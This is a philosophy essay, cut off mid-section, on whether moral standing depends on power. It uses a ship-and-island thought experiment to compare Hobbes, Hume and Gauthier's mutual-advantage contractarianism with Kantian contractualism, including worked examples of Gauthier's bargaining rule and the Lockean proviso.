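# Does moral standing depend on power? Mutual-advantage contractarianism and Kantian contractualism compared

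## What moral standing is, and two ideas of a moral contract

Social contract theories of morality explain moral duties as the terms of an agreement. The rules that bind people are those that they, or suitably idealised versions of them, would accept as a basis for living together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* traces the idea back at least to Protagoras and Epicurus. Thomas Hobbes gave it its recognisably modern form in the seventeenth century. Philosophers now divide these theories into two families. Contractarians, who follow Hobbes, imagine an agreement that self-interested people would make because each of them gains by it. Contractualists, who follow Immanuel Kant, imagine an agreement among equals, each of whom must be able to justify the rules to all the others. The two families differ most clearly when some parties are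 much stronger than others, because a self-interested party has no obvious reason to make terms with someone who can neither help nor harm it.

Suppose an armed ship stops at a small island for water. The only spring also supplies a settlement of forty people, who have no weapons, nothing the crew wants to buy and no way to tell anyone what happens to them. The ship will never come back. If the crew empties the spring, it saves a day's sailing and the islanders go thirsty. The islanders cannot reward the crew for leaving them water or retaliate if it takes it all. Does the crew owe them anything?

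Most people will want to say yes, but it is hard to say why if duties come from agreements and the crew doesn't need one. The same problem appears in Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon describes justice as a compact among people who lack the strength to do wrong without suffering it in return. According to the translator's note in the online Perseids edition, this implies that no really strong man would join. The crew is in the same position as that strong man.

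### Being wronged

A being has moral standing if others owe it duties for its own sake, so that it can be wronged. Asking whether the crew owes the islanders anything is asking whether the islanders have this standing. Many philosophers call it moral status, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* ties it to an entity's mattering morally "for its own sake". Kant's remarks on animals, on one reading, give us reasons to avoid cruelty to them because cruel habits might lead us to mistreat people. Some philosophers who doubt that newborn infants have full moral status still oppose killing them because it would hurt their parents or deprive couples who hope to adopt. These may be excellent reasons, but they are for the sake of someone other than the animal or the infant. Similarly, a captain who spares the spring only to keep the crew from growing lawless has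 treated the islanders well without conceding that they have standing.

The duties that go with standing are directed duties, which are owed to a particular being. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, gives the example of a promise to help a woman called Stephanie move house. Someone who breaks the promise does wrong, and also wrongs Stephanie. The same is true of someone who burns down her house, even a stranger who has never dealt with her. So on the ordinary understanding, a directed duty needs no earlier transaction between the parties, which matters for the island. Margaret Gilbert, however, traces the right to demand things of others to joint commitments, and concedes that strangers then have no moral rights of this kind against one another. Jonker treats her view as a revision of the ordinary notion, which seems right, though a good theory may require one.

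Other duties are not owed to anyone. Scanlon, the leading contractualist of recent decades, grants that we ordinarily call it wrong to cut down a redwood just for fun, and that this wrongness is not simply a matter of what people owe to each other. Jonker adds that a duty to leave the tree alone would have the same force in deliberation as a promise, even though it would be owed to nobody. So hurting X can be wrong without wronging X. In *Distributive Justice*, Vallentyne likewise distinguishes duties owed to someone from duties with respect to someone. A sailor could believe that emptying the spring would be wasteful, brutal, or beneath a decent crew, and still deny that the islanders would have any complaint of their own.

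Who a duty is owed to makes a difference when the duty is breached. On Jonker's account, the being to whom it is owed is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and only that being can forgive the breach. He rejects the view that a directed duty is simply one whose fulfilment only the victim may demand. Third parties may demand it too, and they do well to when the victim is too timid or too unaware to do so. This matters for weak parties, because their failure to press a claim is no evidence that they lack one.

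There is less agreement about what gives a duty its direction. *Directed Duties* (May 2015) discusses theories that appeal to control over the duty, to the standing to demand it, and to interests. The choice of theory affects who can have moral standing. An infant has interests but cannot waive a duty, demand its performance or accept an apology, so an account based on any of those acts needs to let others perform them on the infant's behalf. A theory can therefore include a requirement of ability even before it introduces a contract.

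### Two kinds of agreement

Both families of theory are meant to explain directed duties through an imagined agreement. They differ on why the parties agree, what the parties know about themselves, and who counts as a party.

Contractarians think self-interest motivates people to be moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, drawing on the philosopher Jan Narveson, says people accept moral restraint because others could harm them and because cooperation leaves everyone better off. Contractualists start instead from respect for persons. Both expect people to want to justify themselves to others, but they explain that wish differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, the contractarian regards it as strategic, in that I justify myself to you so that you will do what serves my interests. For the contractualist, wanting to justify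 oneself to others is part of being a moral agent, whether or not it brings any further benefit. On the island, the crew has no strategic reason to justify itself to the islanders, because it can simply take whatever it wants from them.

The two motives reflect two different jobs for the contract. Contractarians such as David Gauthier, who wrote *Morals by Agreement* (1986), want to answer a person who asks why anyone should pay attention to morality at all. Moral premises would not help answer that question, so they try to derive moral reasons from non-moral ones, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contemporary approaches calls their project reductionist. Contractualists assume that moral demands make sense and ask which principles satisfy the basic ones, such as the demand to treat everyone as free and equal. Both projects have limits. A successful contractarian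 argument would persuade even a ruthless captain, but perhaps only as far as the captain's interests reach. A contractualist argument can easily include the islanders, but it assumes an equality that the captain may never have accepted.

Kantian contractualists differ on how much the parties know about themselves. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagines parties who do not know their own talents or possessions, so none can hold out for terms that suit the talented or the well-born. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), lets people know who they are, as Gauthier does, and relies on their concern to justify themselves to everyone else. Rawls and Scanlon thus protect the weak by different means. Rawls's captain has a selfish reason to leave water in the spring, because he might turn out to be one of the islanders. Scanlon's captain knows who holds the guns but must still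 justify his actions to the islanders.

For contractarians, the parties to the contract must be able to reason about their interests and have something to contribute, because everyone included must be able to gain from including everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism describes the condition as an ability to contribute to the social product or at least to threaten to destabilise it. According to Vallentyne, the mutual-advantage view leaves three groups without claims of justice: rational agents too distant in space or time to interact with, rational agents who are nearby but from whom one derives no benefit, and sentient beings that are not rational agents, including many animals and young children. He calls it "a rather radical view". The islanders belong to the second group. Some contractarians dispute the extent of this exclusion. *Contractarianism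 and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (Cohen 2016) argues that the theory is more inclusive than its critics, and at times Gauthier himself, have suggested. Contractualists count people as parties because they are persons, and they base the equal status of persons on a capacity for rational, autonomous agency. The islanders fully have that capacity, even though they lack cannon.

Philosophers use "contractualism" and "contractarian" in different ways. "Contractualism" can cover any view that bases morality on agreement, including Hobbes's, or only Scanlon's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice groups Gauthier, Rawls and Scanlon together as "contractarian". The most useful definition for comparing the two families is narrower than the first but broader than the second. It defines contractualism as the view that moral rules are those that can be justified to each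 person as an equal. This includes Rawls, whose contract is about the basic institutions of a society, as well as Scanlon, whose contract is about what individuals may do to one another. This report says "Scanlon's contractualism" when it means his theory alone.

### What it could mean for standing to track power

The kind of power that matters for the island is the ability to benefit or harm others enough to give them a self-interested reason for restraint. The suspicion that moral standing tracks power combines several claims, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

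The boldest claim is that power decides who is owed anything. If it is true, the crew owes the islanders nothing and cannot wrong them by emptying the spring, however much they suffer. A crew member might still regret their suffering, or think the act wrong in the way that felling the redwood is wrong.

A more modest claim is that power decides how much each party is owed. The islanders would have a little leverage if they knew a safe channel through the reef that the crew would need half a day to find unaided. Both sides would then gain from a deal, and on any view the crew would owe the islanders what it promised them. But if the terms followed bargaining strength, the crew would offer very little, and under the theory that would be the islanders' just share. Rawls described such an outcome as "to each according to his threat advantage". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on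 justice makes a related complaint against Gauthier, whose bargain lets one party claim more as a matter of justice because that party stood to gain more to begin with. A theorist can accept this claim about shares and still reject the claim about exclusion, for example by securing some minimum for everybody and leaving everything above it to bargaining.

Receiving a smaller share does not by itself show that someone has lower moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status warns against inferring status from the strength of the reasons for helping someone. A parent has an extra reason not to kill his own child, but the neighbour's child has the same moral status. Similarly, two partners of equal standing may be owed different sums under a contract. Whether standing itself comes in degrees is a separate question, and Cohen thinks contractarians can allow that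 it does.

The weakest claim is that power decides only whether people honour their duties. On this view, the crew has a duty to leave the islanders their water but will probably take it anyway, because nobody can stop them. Few contractualists would deny this, and there is plenty of historical evidence for it. Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people had made an actual contract, often an unspoken one, to enforce white supremacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism, he used the contract to explain and condemn the arrangement. His own positive theory starts from moral equality. Mills's historical account is consistent with the victims having had full moral standing throughout, which the powerful ignored.

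A contractualist can therefore accept that someone has a duty without a selfish motive to obey it. A contractarian has more trouble keeping the two apart. Gauthier wants norms that rational people have reason to follow, and he lets the problem of compliance shape both the starting point of the bargain and its terms. If the crew has no reason of its own to spare the spring, now or as part of any standing policy that would serve it, a contractarian cannot simply say that the crew is violating a duty, but must first connect that duty to the crew's reasons. A contractualist can therefore observe what strong parties get away with and conclude nothing about whom they can wrong, but on the contractarian account of where duties come from, the observation threatens to lead to such a conclusion.

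### Power and capacity

Contractualists seem to avoid tying moral standing to power by basing it on something in the person. But this is usually an ability, which sounds like a kind of strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, for example, places the distinctive value of human life in the capacity to assess reasons and justifications. A critic could reply that contractualists have only replaced physical power with intellectual power.

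The reply overlooks that power is relative to others, while the capacity to weigh reasons is not. The islanders might be formidable against a rowing boat of unarmed fishermen, but they are helpless against the ship, though nothing about them has changed. Their capacity to weigh reasons is the same whoever lands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status, accounts that ground full status in sophisticated cognitive capacities make it depend on what individuals can do on their own, not on their relations to others. On such an account, the islanders keep their standing when a better-armed ship arrives, whereas a theory that rests standing on power may imply that they lose it.

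Power and the capacity to assess reasons can also vary independently. A colony of bees that pollinates a farmer's orchard has power in the relevant sense, because the farmer has a self-interested reason not to poison it, but it cannot assess reasons. (The bees still would not be parties to a contractarian bargain, because contractarians of Gauthier's kind require parties to be rational agents as well as to have power.) Conversely, a person with a severe physical disability may understand perfectly what justice requires but be unable to do much for anyone. The entry on justice in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view inspired by Rawls on which such a person falls within the scope of justice, because what counts is having the capacity to act on principles of justice, even if bodily weakness prevents its exercise.

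Still, the critic is partly right. Any requirement that a being have some capacity before it has standing is an ability condition, and it excludes beings who lack that ability. Where theorists treat the capacity as a threshold, everyone who meets it has the same standing, however far they exceed it. This protects slow-witted people who meet the threshold from cleverer ones, but it doesn't protect anyone below it. If an infant were on the island in place of the forty adults, it would have neither power over the crew nor, yet, the capacity to assess a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* makes the general point that the beings who can recognise moral claims are not the same class as the beings who can be morally wronged. If that is right, a contractualist who wants to say that the infant can be wronged must base its standing on something other than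 its own grasp of reasons.

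## Hobbes and Hume on obligation between unequals

The crew in the island case has nothing to fear from the islanders. Hobbes built his political theory on the opposite assumption, that nobody is so much stronger than other people that he can safely ignore them. In *Leviathan* (1651), written after a decade of civil war in England, he wanted to show why people who care mainly about their own survival should accept moral rules and a government to enforce them. He also considered what would follow if someone were that much stronger.

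### Why equals make peace

Hobbes grants that people differ in strength and cleverness, but he thinks the differences are too small to matter. The weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks minds are more equal still, because prudence comes from experience and because nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, which is usually a sign of equal distribution. His argument relies on the danger each person poses to every other, not on equal worth.

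Because people are equally able, they are equally hopeful of getting what they want, and two people who want the same thing and can't share it become enemies. Even someone with modest wants has reason to strike first, because waiting leaves him exposed. Some people also fight for reputation. Without a common power to keep them in awe, they live in a war of all against all, by which Hobbes means a constant readiness to fight, not continuous battle. In that condition nothing is unjust. Each person has what Hobbes calls the right of nature, the liberty to use his own power as he judges best to preserve his life. Since anything might help him against his enemies, this liberty extends to everything, even to other people's bodies. It is a right only in the sense that he does no wrong by exercising it, and it puts nobody else under a duty.

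While everyone keeps this liberty, nobody is safe, however strong or wise. Each person therefore has reason to seek peace and to give up as much of this liberty as others are willing to give up. If the others refuse, he has no reason to give up his own, because he would only make himself their prey.

In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes defines injustice as the breaking of a covenant, roughly an agreement that someone has yet to carry out. One can commit an "injury", his word for wronging somebody, only against the person with whom one made the covenant. If a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger and the servant keeps it, the stranger suffers the loss but the servant injures only the master, whom he had agreed to obey. On this very narrow theory of directed duties, the crew can damage the islanders but can't injure them, because it has promised them nothing.

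The same chapter contains the law that each person must acknowledge others as his equals by nature. Hobbes's argument for it is meant to hold whether or not people are in fact equal. If nature has made them equal, they should admit it, and if it has not, they should admit equality anyway, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. It follows that nobody may reserve a right for himself that he would deny to the rest. Hobbes lists control of one's own body and the enjoyment of air and water among the rights that everyone must keep, so islanders with a place at the negotiations would have kept their spring.

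Equal status is therefore a condition of peace. Hobbes's argument does not require people to be exactly equal, only to insist on being treated as equals. But their insistence gives others a reason to comply only if a war with them would be worth avoiding. The islanders may think themselves as good as any sailor and refuse all other terms, but the crew has no such reason to comply and will fill its barrels anyway.

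Most commentators, including Gauthier, take Hobbes's equality to rest on this rough parity of ability. In *Democratic Tendencies in Hobbes's Leviathan*, Meier (2018) argues instead that Hobbes starts from each person's equal natural right to judge how to preserve herself, since no universal standard of human perfection exists by which to rank people. She also argues that he means the law of equality as a real condition on how a state treats its subjects. Her reading fits Hobbes's scorn for Aristotle's view that the wise are natural masters. But it would not help the weak much against an overwhelmingly strong party, because an equal natural right is a liberty that the strong party also has and still needs a reason to give up.

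Hobbes's defence of keeping covenants also depends on rough equality. He imagines a "fool" who holds that breaking a covenant may be reasonable, particularly when the gain would put him beyond the power of other men. Hobbes replies that nobody can hope to survive a state of war without confederates, and that a man who openly thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can expect them to accept him only by mistake. This is a good answer to an ordinary cheat, but not to someone who needs no allies. It also does not apply to the crew, which has no covenant with the islanders to break. Sailors who empty a stranger's spring may keep every promise they make to one another, so their shipmates have no new reason to distrust them.

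### Irresistible power

In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers what would happen if someone had irresistible power. By nature, he says, everyone had a right to everything, including a right to rule all the others. Because none of them could enforce this right, they gave it up and set up a sovereign by consent for their own safety. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason to join them. He could have ruled and defended both himself and them as he saw fit, and his dominion would have come "naturally", without any covenant.

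Hobbes uses the argument to explain God's right to rule, which God has "not as Creator, and Gracious; but as Omnipotent". He also uses it to explain why good people suffer. Job's friends infer from his afflictions that he must have sinned. As Hobbes reads the story, God declares Job innocent and justifies the afflictions by his own power, asking where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth. For Hobbes, God may justly afflict people who have not sinned, as he does animals, which cannot sin.

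Hobbes reaches this conclusion through a hypothetical man, and the only fact about God he relies on is that nobody can resist him. The reasoning would therefore apply to any agent with the same advantage, whether a conqueror or an AI system. Such an agent would keep the liberty that everyone else has reason to surrender, rather than gain a new right by being strong. Byron (2021), in *Hobbes on Submission to God*, explains that dominion is a liberty, and that whoever is at liberty to do something to others does not wrong them by doing it. So weaker beings would have no moral standing in relation to this agent, though they could still wrong one another by breaking covenants made among themselves.

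No human being has such power over everyone, since even an emperor has to sleep and trust his guards. But the crew, which could not defy a navy, still has forty islanders at its mercy for an afternoon. Hobbes does not discuss a case like this in the chapter, but he gives one's own safety as the reason for laying down one's natural right, and the islanders do not threaten the crew's safety. If the crew's sovereign at home had forbidden it to rob islanders, it would have a duty to leave the islanders their water, but it would owe that duty to the sovereign, much as the servant in Hobbes's example owes the payment to his master and not to the stranger.

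It is unclear why Hobbes's argument should leave an agent whom nobody can threaten free to hurt people for amusement. In chapter 14 he derives the right to everything from danger, because a person surrounded by enemies may need anything at all, and such an agent is in no danger. In chapter 31 he takes the unlimited right as already established, and gives God the right to afflict people "at his pleasure". A more cautious Hobbesian might say that the right shrinks as the danger does. Even then, the weak would have no complaint of their own, because on Hobbes's definition there is no injury without a broken covenant. He does recognise bad conduct that injures nobody. A sovereign, he says, can commit "iniquity" against his subjects but never injustice, because they have authorised whatever he does. A cruel omnipotent agent might be iniquitous in a similar sense, but its victims would still have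 no claim against it.

Scholars disagree about whether irresistible power also obliges the weak to obey. Hobbes said that it does in an earlier book, *De Cive* (1642), as the Hobbes scholar Aloysius Martinich has pointed out. Byron replies that Hobbes dropped the argument from both the English and the Latin versions of *Leviathan*, where people become obliged only by their own voluntary act. He also relies on Hobbes's list of those who are not God's subjects, which includes animals and stones, since they understand no commands, but also atheists and people who believe in a God who takes no interest in human affairs. God has power over all of these, yet Hobbes calls the unbelievers God's enemies, not disobedient subjects. Byron concludes that God's subjects owe obedience because they have submitted to him by acknowledging his providence, in words or through acts such as prayer. Byron admits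 that this is a reconstruction, since Hobbes never explains how anyone submits to God. But the exclusion of atheists is strong evidence for it, because if power alone created obligations, it would oblige atheists too.

If Byron is right, Hobbes did not hold that might makes right in the fullest sense. On Byron's reading, overwhelming strength permits its owner to rule but doesn't oblige others to cooperate, so islanders who hid their water from the crew would do no wrong. The two readings differ only on what the weak owe. On both, the strong owe the weak nothing, even after the weak submit, since on Byron's reading God can wrong neither his subjects nor his enemies.

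Hobbes describes victors who spare their enemies' lives on condition that they obey, so people defeated by a human conqueror can at least offer obedience in exchange for their lives. An agent with no use for obedience would have no reason to accept that offer.

### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume, writing about a century after Hobbes, reached a milder conclusion about the powerless because he thought people are moved by sympathy as well as self-interest. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that justice exists because it is useful. Rules of property would serve no purpose if goods were unlimited or everyone were perfectly generous. He argues that they would also serve none in our dealings with rational creatures who lived among us but were so weak in body and mind that they could not resist us, or ever make us feel the effects of their resentment, whatever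 we did to them. The laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us at all, and they could have no rights or property against us: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Zagorac (2015) quotes the passage in full in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*.

The creatures are rational and can resent what we do to them, yet they are excluded from justice because their resentment can't harm us. The islanders are in almost the same position, and they would hold a possession like the spring by the crew's permission.

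Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, in *Morals* (1788), thought that this passage discredited the whole theory. He argued that if the creatures have no rights because they cannot defend themselves, then right originates in power, which was Hobbes's doctrine. He also noticed that Hume elsewhere bases justice on its usefulness to ourselves or to others, but here must mean usefulness to ourselves alone, since just treatment would be very useful to the creatures.

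Hume's theory offers an answer to the second complaint. On Sugden's (2019) reading in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, Hume accounts for justice in two stages. Rules that secure possessions, exchange and promises arise because each person gains when people generally follow them. People then come to disapprove of breaches through sympathy with those who suffer from them. The first stage would never begin between us and the powerless creatures, because we would gain nothing by restraint. Justice is useless here to the party who would have to exercise it. That explains why Hume's idea of usefulness narrows, but it concedes Reid's main charge as far as justice is concerned, because rules for people to approve of exist only where both sides can gain from having them. Gauthier later revived this line of thought as a theory of rational bargaining.

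Hume connected the thought experiment with European conquest. He wrote that the great superiority of Europeans over the native peoples of the Americas had tempted the Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to these peoples as we would to the powerless creatures, and that they had "thrown off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests that he thought the settlers were mistaken and that justice did apply. Sugden remarks that Hume says too little for us to know how he would have defended the charge of injustice. The defence that fits his theory best is that native peoples could resist and retaliate, so the settlers had overestimated their weakness. But then the same seizures of land might not have been unjust if the settlers had had better weapons. According to Reid, Hume makes a similar remark about women, who in his view enjoy social rights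 only because their charm and skill give them some power over men. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, takes the imaginary creatures to be a class of slaves whose interests, like those of animals, need not count in the conventions that produce duties of justice.

### How much humanity protects

Sugden, replying to a recent defender of justice as mutual advantage, thinks such criticism misunderstands what Hume means by justice. For Hume, we have an obligation when people would disapprove of our failing to act, and failures of humanity arouse disapproval just as injustice does. A father's duty to care for his children is as strict as a duty to repay a debt, and a rich man has a moral obligation to give part of his surplus to people in need. Sugden adds that eighteenth-century British law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes, and that Hume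 may have seen this as making an obligation of humanity law. On this reading, justice and humanity differ in what causes the feeling of obligation, but not necessarily in moral force or in whether the law enforces them.

Sugden takes his evidence from Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, which Sugden considers the deeper work, although Hume asked readers to treat his later books as definitive. Still, the passage about the creatures supports Sugden, because Hume says there that the laws of humanity would *bind* us. Sugden seems right that a duty of humanity need not be optional. However, his examples are a man's own children and the poor of his own country, and it is less clear that Hume would think we owe outsiders an equally strict duty.

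Zagorac doubts that he would. She argues that humanity, as Hume describes it, lets us feel for any creature that suffers but moves us to help only a few. Hume thinks that nature has wisely made us care more about a small benefit to our friends than a great one to a distant country, and he says that we would do few things for other people from disinterested motives. Zagorac finds no basis in Hume for calling someone vicious because his kindness stops at his own circle, and she concludes that humanity doesn't protect the vulnerable well enough. Much of her evidence is about giving help, whereas the crew only has to leave some water behind. Sympathy may be better at preventing cruelty than at producing generosity. But someone's suffering has to arouse it, and no one on the island will be thirsty until after the ship has sailed.

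Gentle treatment also allows the strong to take a great deal from the weak. Hume says that the creatures must immediately give up whatever we covet, and a master who took their land and labour without harshness might stay within the laws of humanity. Rules of property settle in advance what belongs to whom, so a debtor can't decide how much he owes, but under the laws of humanity the stronger party judges how much kindness the weaker one needs. The weak are therefore safer with rules of property, whose content is fixed, even if the duty of humanity binds just as strictly.

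It is also uncertain whether inhumane treatment would *wrong* the creatures. In the *Treatise*, Hume says that failing to relieve the miserable is immoral because it proves that we lack the natural sentiments of humanity. This locates the fault in the agent's character, as when a sailor says that emptying the spring is beneath a decent crew. But a humane person responds to the creature's suffering, not to some further benefit of being kind, and this brings Hume much closer than Hobbes to granting the powerless moral standing. Zagorac says that the creatures can be victims of inhumanity though not of injustice. That seems a fair description of Hume's view, but Hume denies them any rights, so they can demand nothing from those who mistreat them. They would have to rely on the feelings of the strong, which by Hume's own account often failed in the Americas.

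## Gauthier's bargain and those who cannot contribute

Hume thought the powerless had to rely on the sympathy of the strong. David Gauthier wanted a morality that would hold even among people with no sympathy, and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he tried to derive one from rational choice alone. He argues that agents who care only about their own goals, whatever those are, still have reason to accept moral constraints, because they will achieve less without them.

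### Why an egoist should become a cooperator

In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), lectures that he gave while finishing the book, Gauthier argues from premises that an egoist already accepts. He uses "egoist" broadly, for anyone whose goals do not depend on other people's interests, such as a man who wants only money or a woman who wants only to save an ancient forest. He tries to show such people that they will get less of what they want if they always do whatever serves their goals best. Plato would instead tell them that their goals are mistaken, and Kant would tell them that reason demands universal laws.

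The philosopher Christopher Morris (1988) worries about this starting point because people are not entirely self-interested, and it is no virtue in a theory that its assumptions are literally false. But the assumption of self-interest makes Gauthier's task harder. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh, 1989) quotes a passage in which Gauthier declines to suppose that people have any emotional reluctance to be selfish, because that would weaken the opponent he has to beat.

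One of Gauthier's examples is a game in which two players each show heads or tails. If both show heads, each wins $2, and if both show tails, each wins $1. If they differ, the one who shows tails wins $3 and the one who shows heads loses $3. Tails pays better whatever the other player does, so two egoists will show tails and take a dollar each when they could have had two. Larger groups face the same problem. Suppose each of ten people can pay $5 to provide a benefit worth $1 to each of the ten. If everyone pays, everyone is $5 better off, but each person comes out $4 ahead by not paying, so a group of egoists ends up with nothing.

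Gauthier's solution is a change of disposition. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and looks after herself when dealing with anyone else. She shows heads to a fellow cooperator even though tails would win her another dollar. An egoist never gets the chance to win that extra dollar from her, because she recognizes him as an egoist and shows him tails. An egoist who understands this has an egoistic reason to become a constrained maximizer, a choice Gauthier calls "the egoist's last act as an egoist".

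People gain from the new disposition only if others can recognise it. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximizers, that any two of them recognise each other four times in five and otherwise both show tails, and that they mistake an egoist for a constrained maximizer one time in ten. With Gauthier's payoffs, a constrained maximizer then averages $1.20 a game and an egoist $1.10. If they make that mistake one time in five, the averages are $1.00 and $1.20, so the egoist does better. Gauthier accepts that this is an empirical matter. Koons (1994) calls the condition Gauthier relies on mutual translucency, which means that people cannot read one another perfectly but that a person is more likely to pass for a constrained maximizer if she is one. So the theory gives less protection to someone who can't tell honest people from skilled liars, because a skilled liar has no need to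 be honest with him.

Gauthier applies his argument even to a person who will face such a choice only once in her life, so it does not depend on reputation. This is an advance on Hobbes's reply to the fool, and it would help the islanders if they had something to offer. Suppose they agreed to guide the ship through the reef in return for half the water in the spring. Once the ship was safely inside, a crew of constrained maximizers would take only its half, even though nobody could punish it for taking the rest and it would never see the islanders again.

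MacIntosh asks how it could be rational for such a crew to keep its word. Gauthier says that rational choice satisfies the agent's present preferences as fully as possible, and once the ship is through the reef, the crew would do that by taking all the water. If the crew's disposition works like a mechanism it can't switch off, acquiring it may have been rational, but the resulting restraint is neither rational nor voluntary. If instead the crew has come to prefer dealing fairly with fair dealers, it keeps its word voluntarily, but it is no longer constrained, since it is doing what it most wants. MacIntosh thinks Gauthier should accept this second account. On either account, though, the disposition extends only to those who share it. As Koons describes the theory, rational agents show restraint toward others only in exchange for similar restraint.

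### Dividing the gains

People who are willing to cooperate must still agree on terms. Suppose a farmer in a valley can grow 60 units of food on her own and a farmer on the hill above can grow 10. If they share water and labour, they can grow 100 together. The disagreement point, which is what each gets without an agreement, is 60 and 10, and the remaining 30 is the cooperative surplus. Many ways of dividing the surplus would leave both better off, so self-interest alone doesn't determine which they should choose.

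Gauthier's answer in the 1986 book is a rule called minimax relative concession. Each party begins by claiming the most she could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. The valley farmer claims 90, because her neighbour would refuse anything less than 10, and the hill farmer claims 40. Together they have claimed 130 units out of 100, so they must make concessions. Gauthier measures each concession as a fraction of what that party could have gained:

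relative concession = (maximum claim − share received) ÷ (maximum claim − disagreement payoff)

The rule selects the outcome in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. Here, the valley farmer gets 75 and the hill farmer gets 25. The valley farmer's relative concession is (90 − 75) ÷ (90 − 60), or one half, and the hill farmer's is (40 − 25) ÷ (40 − 10), also one half. If the valley farmer held out for 80, her own concession would fall to a third and her neighbour's would rise to two thirds. Gauthier thinks no rational person can expect others to accept worse terms than she would accept herself.

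The farmers split the surplus evenly, but only because each could have gained the same amount. If a venture could bring one partner up to 40 units and the other up to 20, and the second loses one unit for every two the first gains, equal relative concessions give them 20 and 10. In both cases the parties also keep whatever inequality they started with.

Gauthier keeps some kinds of advantage out of the bargain. He imagines it taking place before any existing social arrangements, so nobody can exploit an inherited title. An ideally rational representative speaks for each person, so nobody gains by being a better negotiator. He still lets differences in natural talent affect the bargain. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, finds this combination ad hoc, because people enter the bargain with unequal mental and physical capacities but exactly equal bargaining skill. Gauthier can reply that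 he wants to know what it would be rational to accept, not who would win an argument. But he then needs a separate reason to let people's other natural advantages count.

### The Lockean proviso

The rule of division takes the disagreement point as given, so a party who can change that point can change the outcome. The valley farmer might raid the hill before the talks and take 8 of her neighbour's 10 units. Or she might threaten to burn all 10, even though she would lose 5 of her own units by doing so.

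| Before the bargain | Disagreement payoffs (valley, hill) | Surplus | Final shares (valley, hill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each farmer leaves the other alone | 60, 10 | 30 | 75, 25 |
| The valley farmer has seized 8 units | 68, 2 | 30 | 83, 17 |
| The valley farmer threatens to burn the hill crop | 55, 0 | 45 | 77.5, 22.5 |

The bargain turns the raid into a permanent transfer of 8 units. The threat is profitable too, because once they agree, the valley farmer never has to carry it out, which she would lose by doing.

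Gauthier rejects both baselines. The economist James Buchanan started the bargain from the outcome of non-cooperative interaction, which can include the proceeds of raids. John Harsanyi, also an economist, started it from the point the parties would reach by carrying out their threats. Gauthier doubts that agreements on such terms would last. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post on the book, quotes his description of someone who seizes the products of his labour and then offers a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." The hill farmer would still gain by accepting 17 units instead of 2, but she would keep resisting an arrangement that only force had made attractive.

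Gauthier therefore requires the parties to respect what he calls the Lockean proviso before they bargain. It forbids improving one's own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. He judges both changes against what each party could expect if the other were absent. Without the valley farmer, her neighbour would have had 10 units, so the raid does not affect the bargain and the shares return to 75 and 25. As Lehning explains, the proviso gives each person an exclusive right to her own body and abilities, and a right to full compensation if others take the fruits of her labour. It does not require anyone to help, so if the hill crop failed for some other reason, the valley farmer could let her neighbour starve without worsening the neighbour's situation in Gauthier's sense.

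The proviso also leaves the original gap between 60 and 10 untouched if it reflects a difference in talent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism warns that unequal talents could bring back the possibility of dominance even where nobody has gained anything by force. Lehning objects, more fundamentally, that the rights in the proviso are not themselves the product of an agreement. He thinks Gauthier's arguments for them come close to assuming what they should prove.

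Even if the proviso covers the islanders, it may not protect their spring. If the island were empty, the crew would find the same spring and drain it. Draining it now therefore leaves the crew no better off than it would be without the islanders, and leaving some water would make it worse off. Since the proviso lets people worsen another's situation to avoid worsening their own, it seems to permit the crew to take everything. It would not permit the crew to empty a well the islanders had dug, because there would be no water without them and the crew would be living off their work. Nor could the crew force them to carry the barrels. Gauthier does allow exclusive property in natural resources, but he justifies it by the benefits that specialisation and trade bring to everyone, and the islanders have nothing to trade. The proviso therefore protects people better against exploitation than against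 strangers who take natural resources they need.

The crew may also have no reason to respect the proviso. Gauthier argues that cooperation without it tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, entrenched history or differences in technology. That should worry a valley farmer who needs her neighbour's willing work year after year, but the crew relies on its superior weapons for one afternoon and needs no cooperation from the islanders.

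### Parties who add nothing

Suppose the farmers have a bedridden neighbour who can grow nothing and would add nothing to the 100 units they grow together. If she joined the bargain on equal terms, she could claim up to 30 units, and equal relative concessions would give the three of them 70, 20 and 10. Each farmer would then have 5 units fewer than under an agreement without her, so they would leave her out. Gauthier therefore limits each person's claim to a surplus that she helps to produce. The neighbour helps to produce none, so her maximum claim equals her disagreement payoff. The denominator of the formula is then zero, and there is no concession to measure.

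A person who cannot contribute loses her share when the others decide whom to bargain with, before they divide anything. A fairer rule for dividing the surplus would not help her, because it would still apply only to the parties to the bargain.

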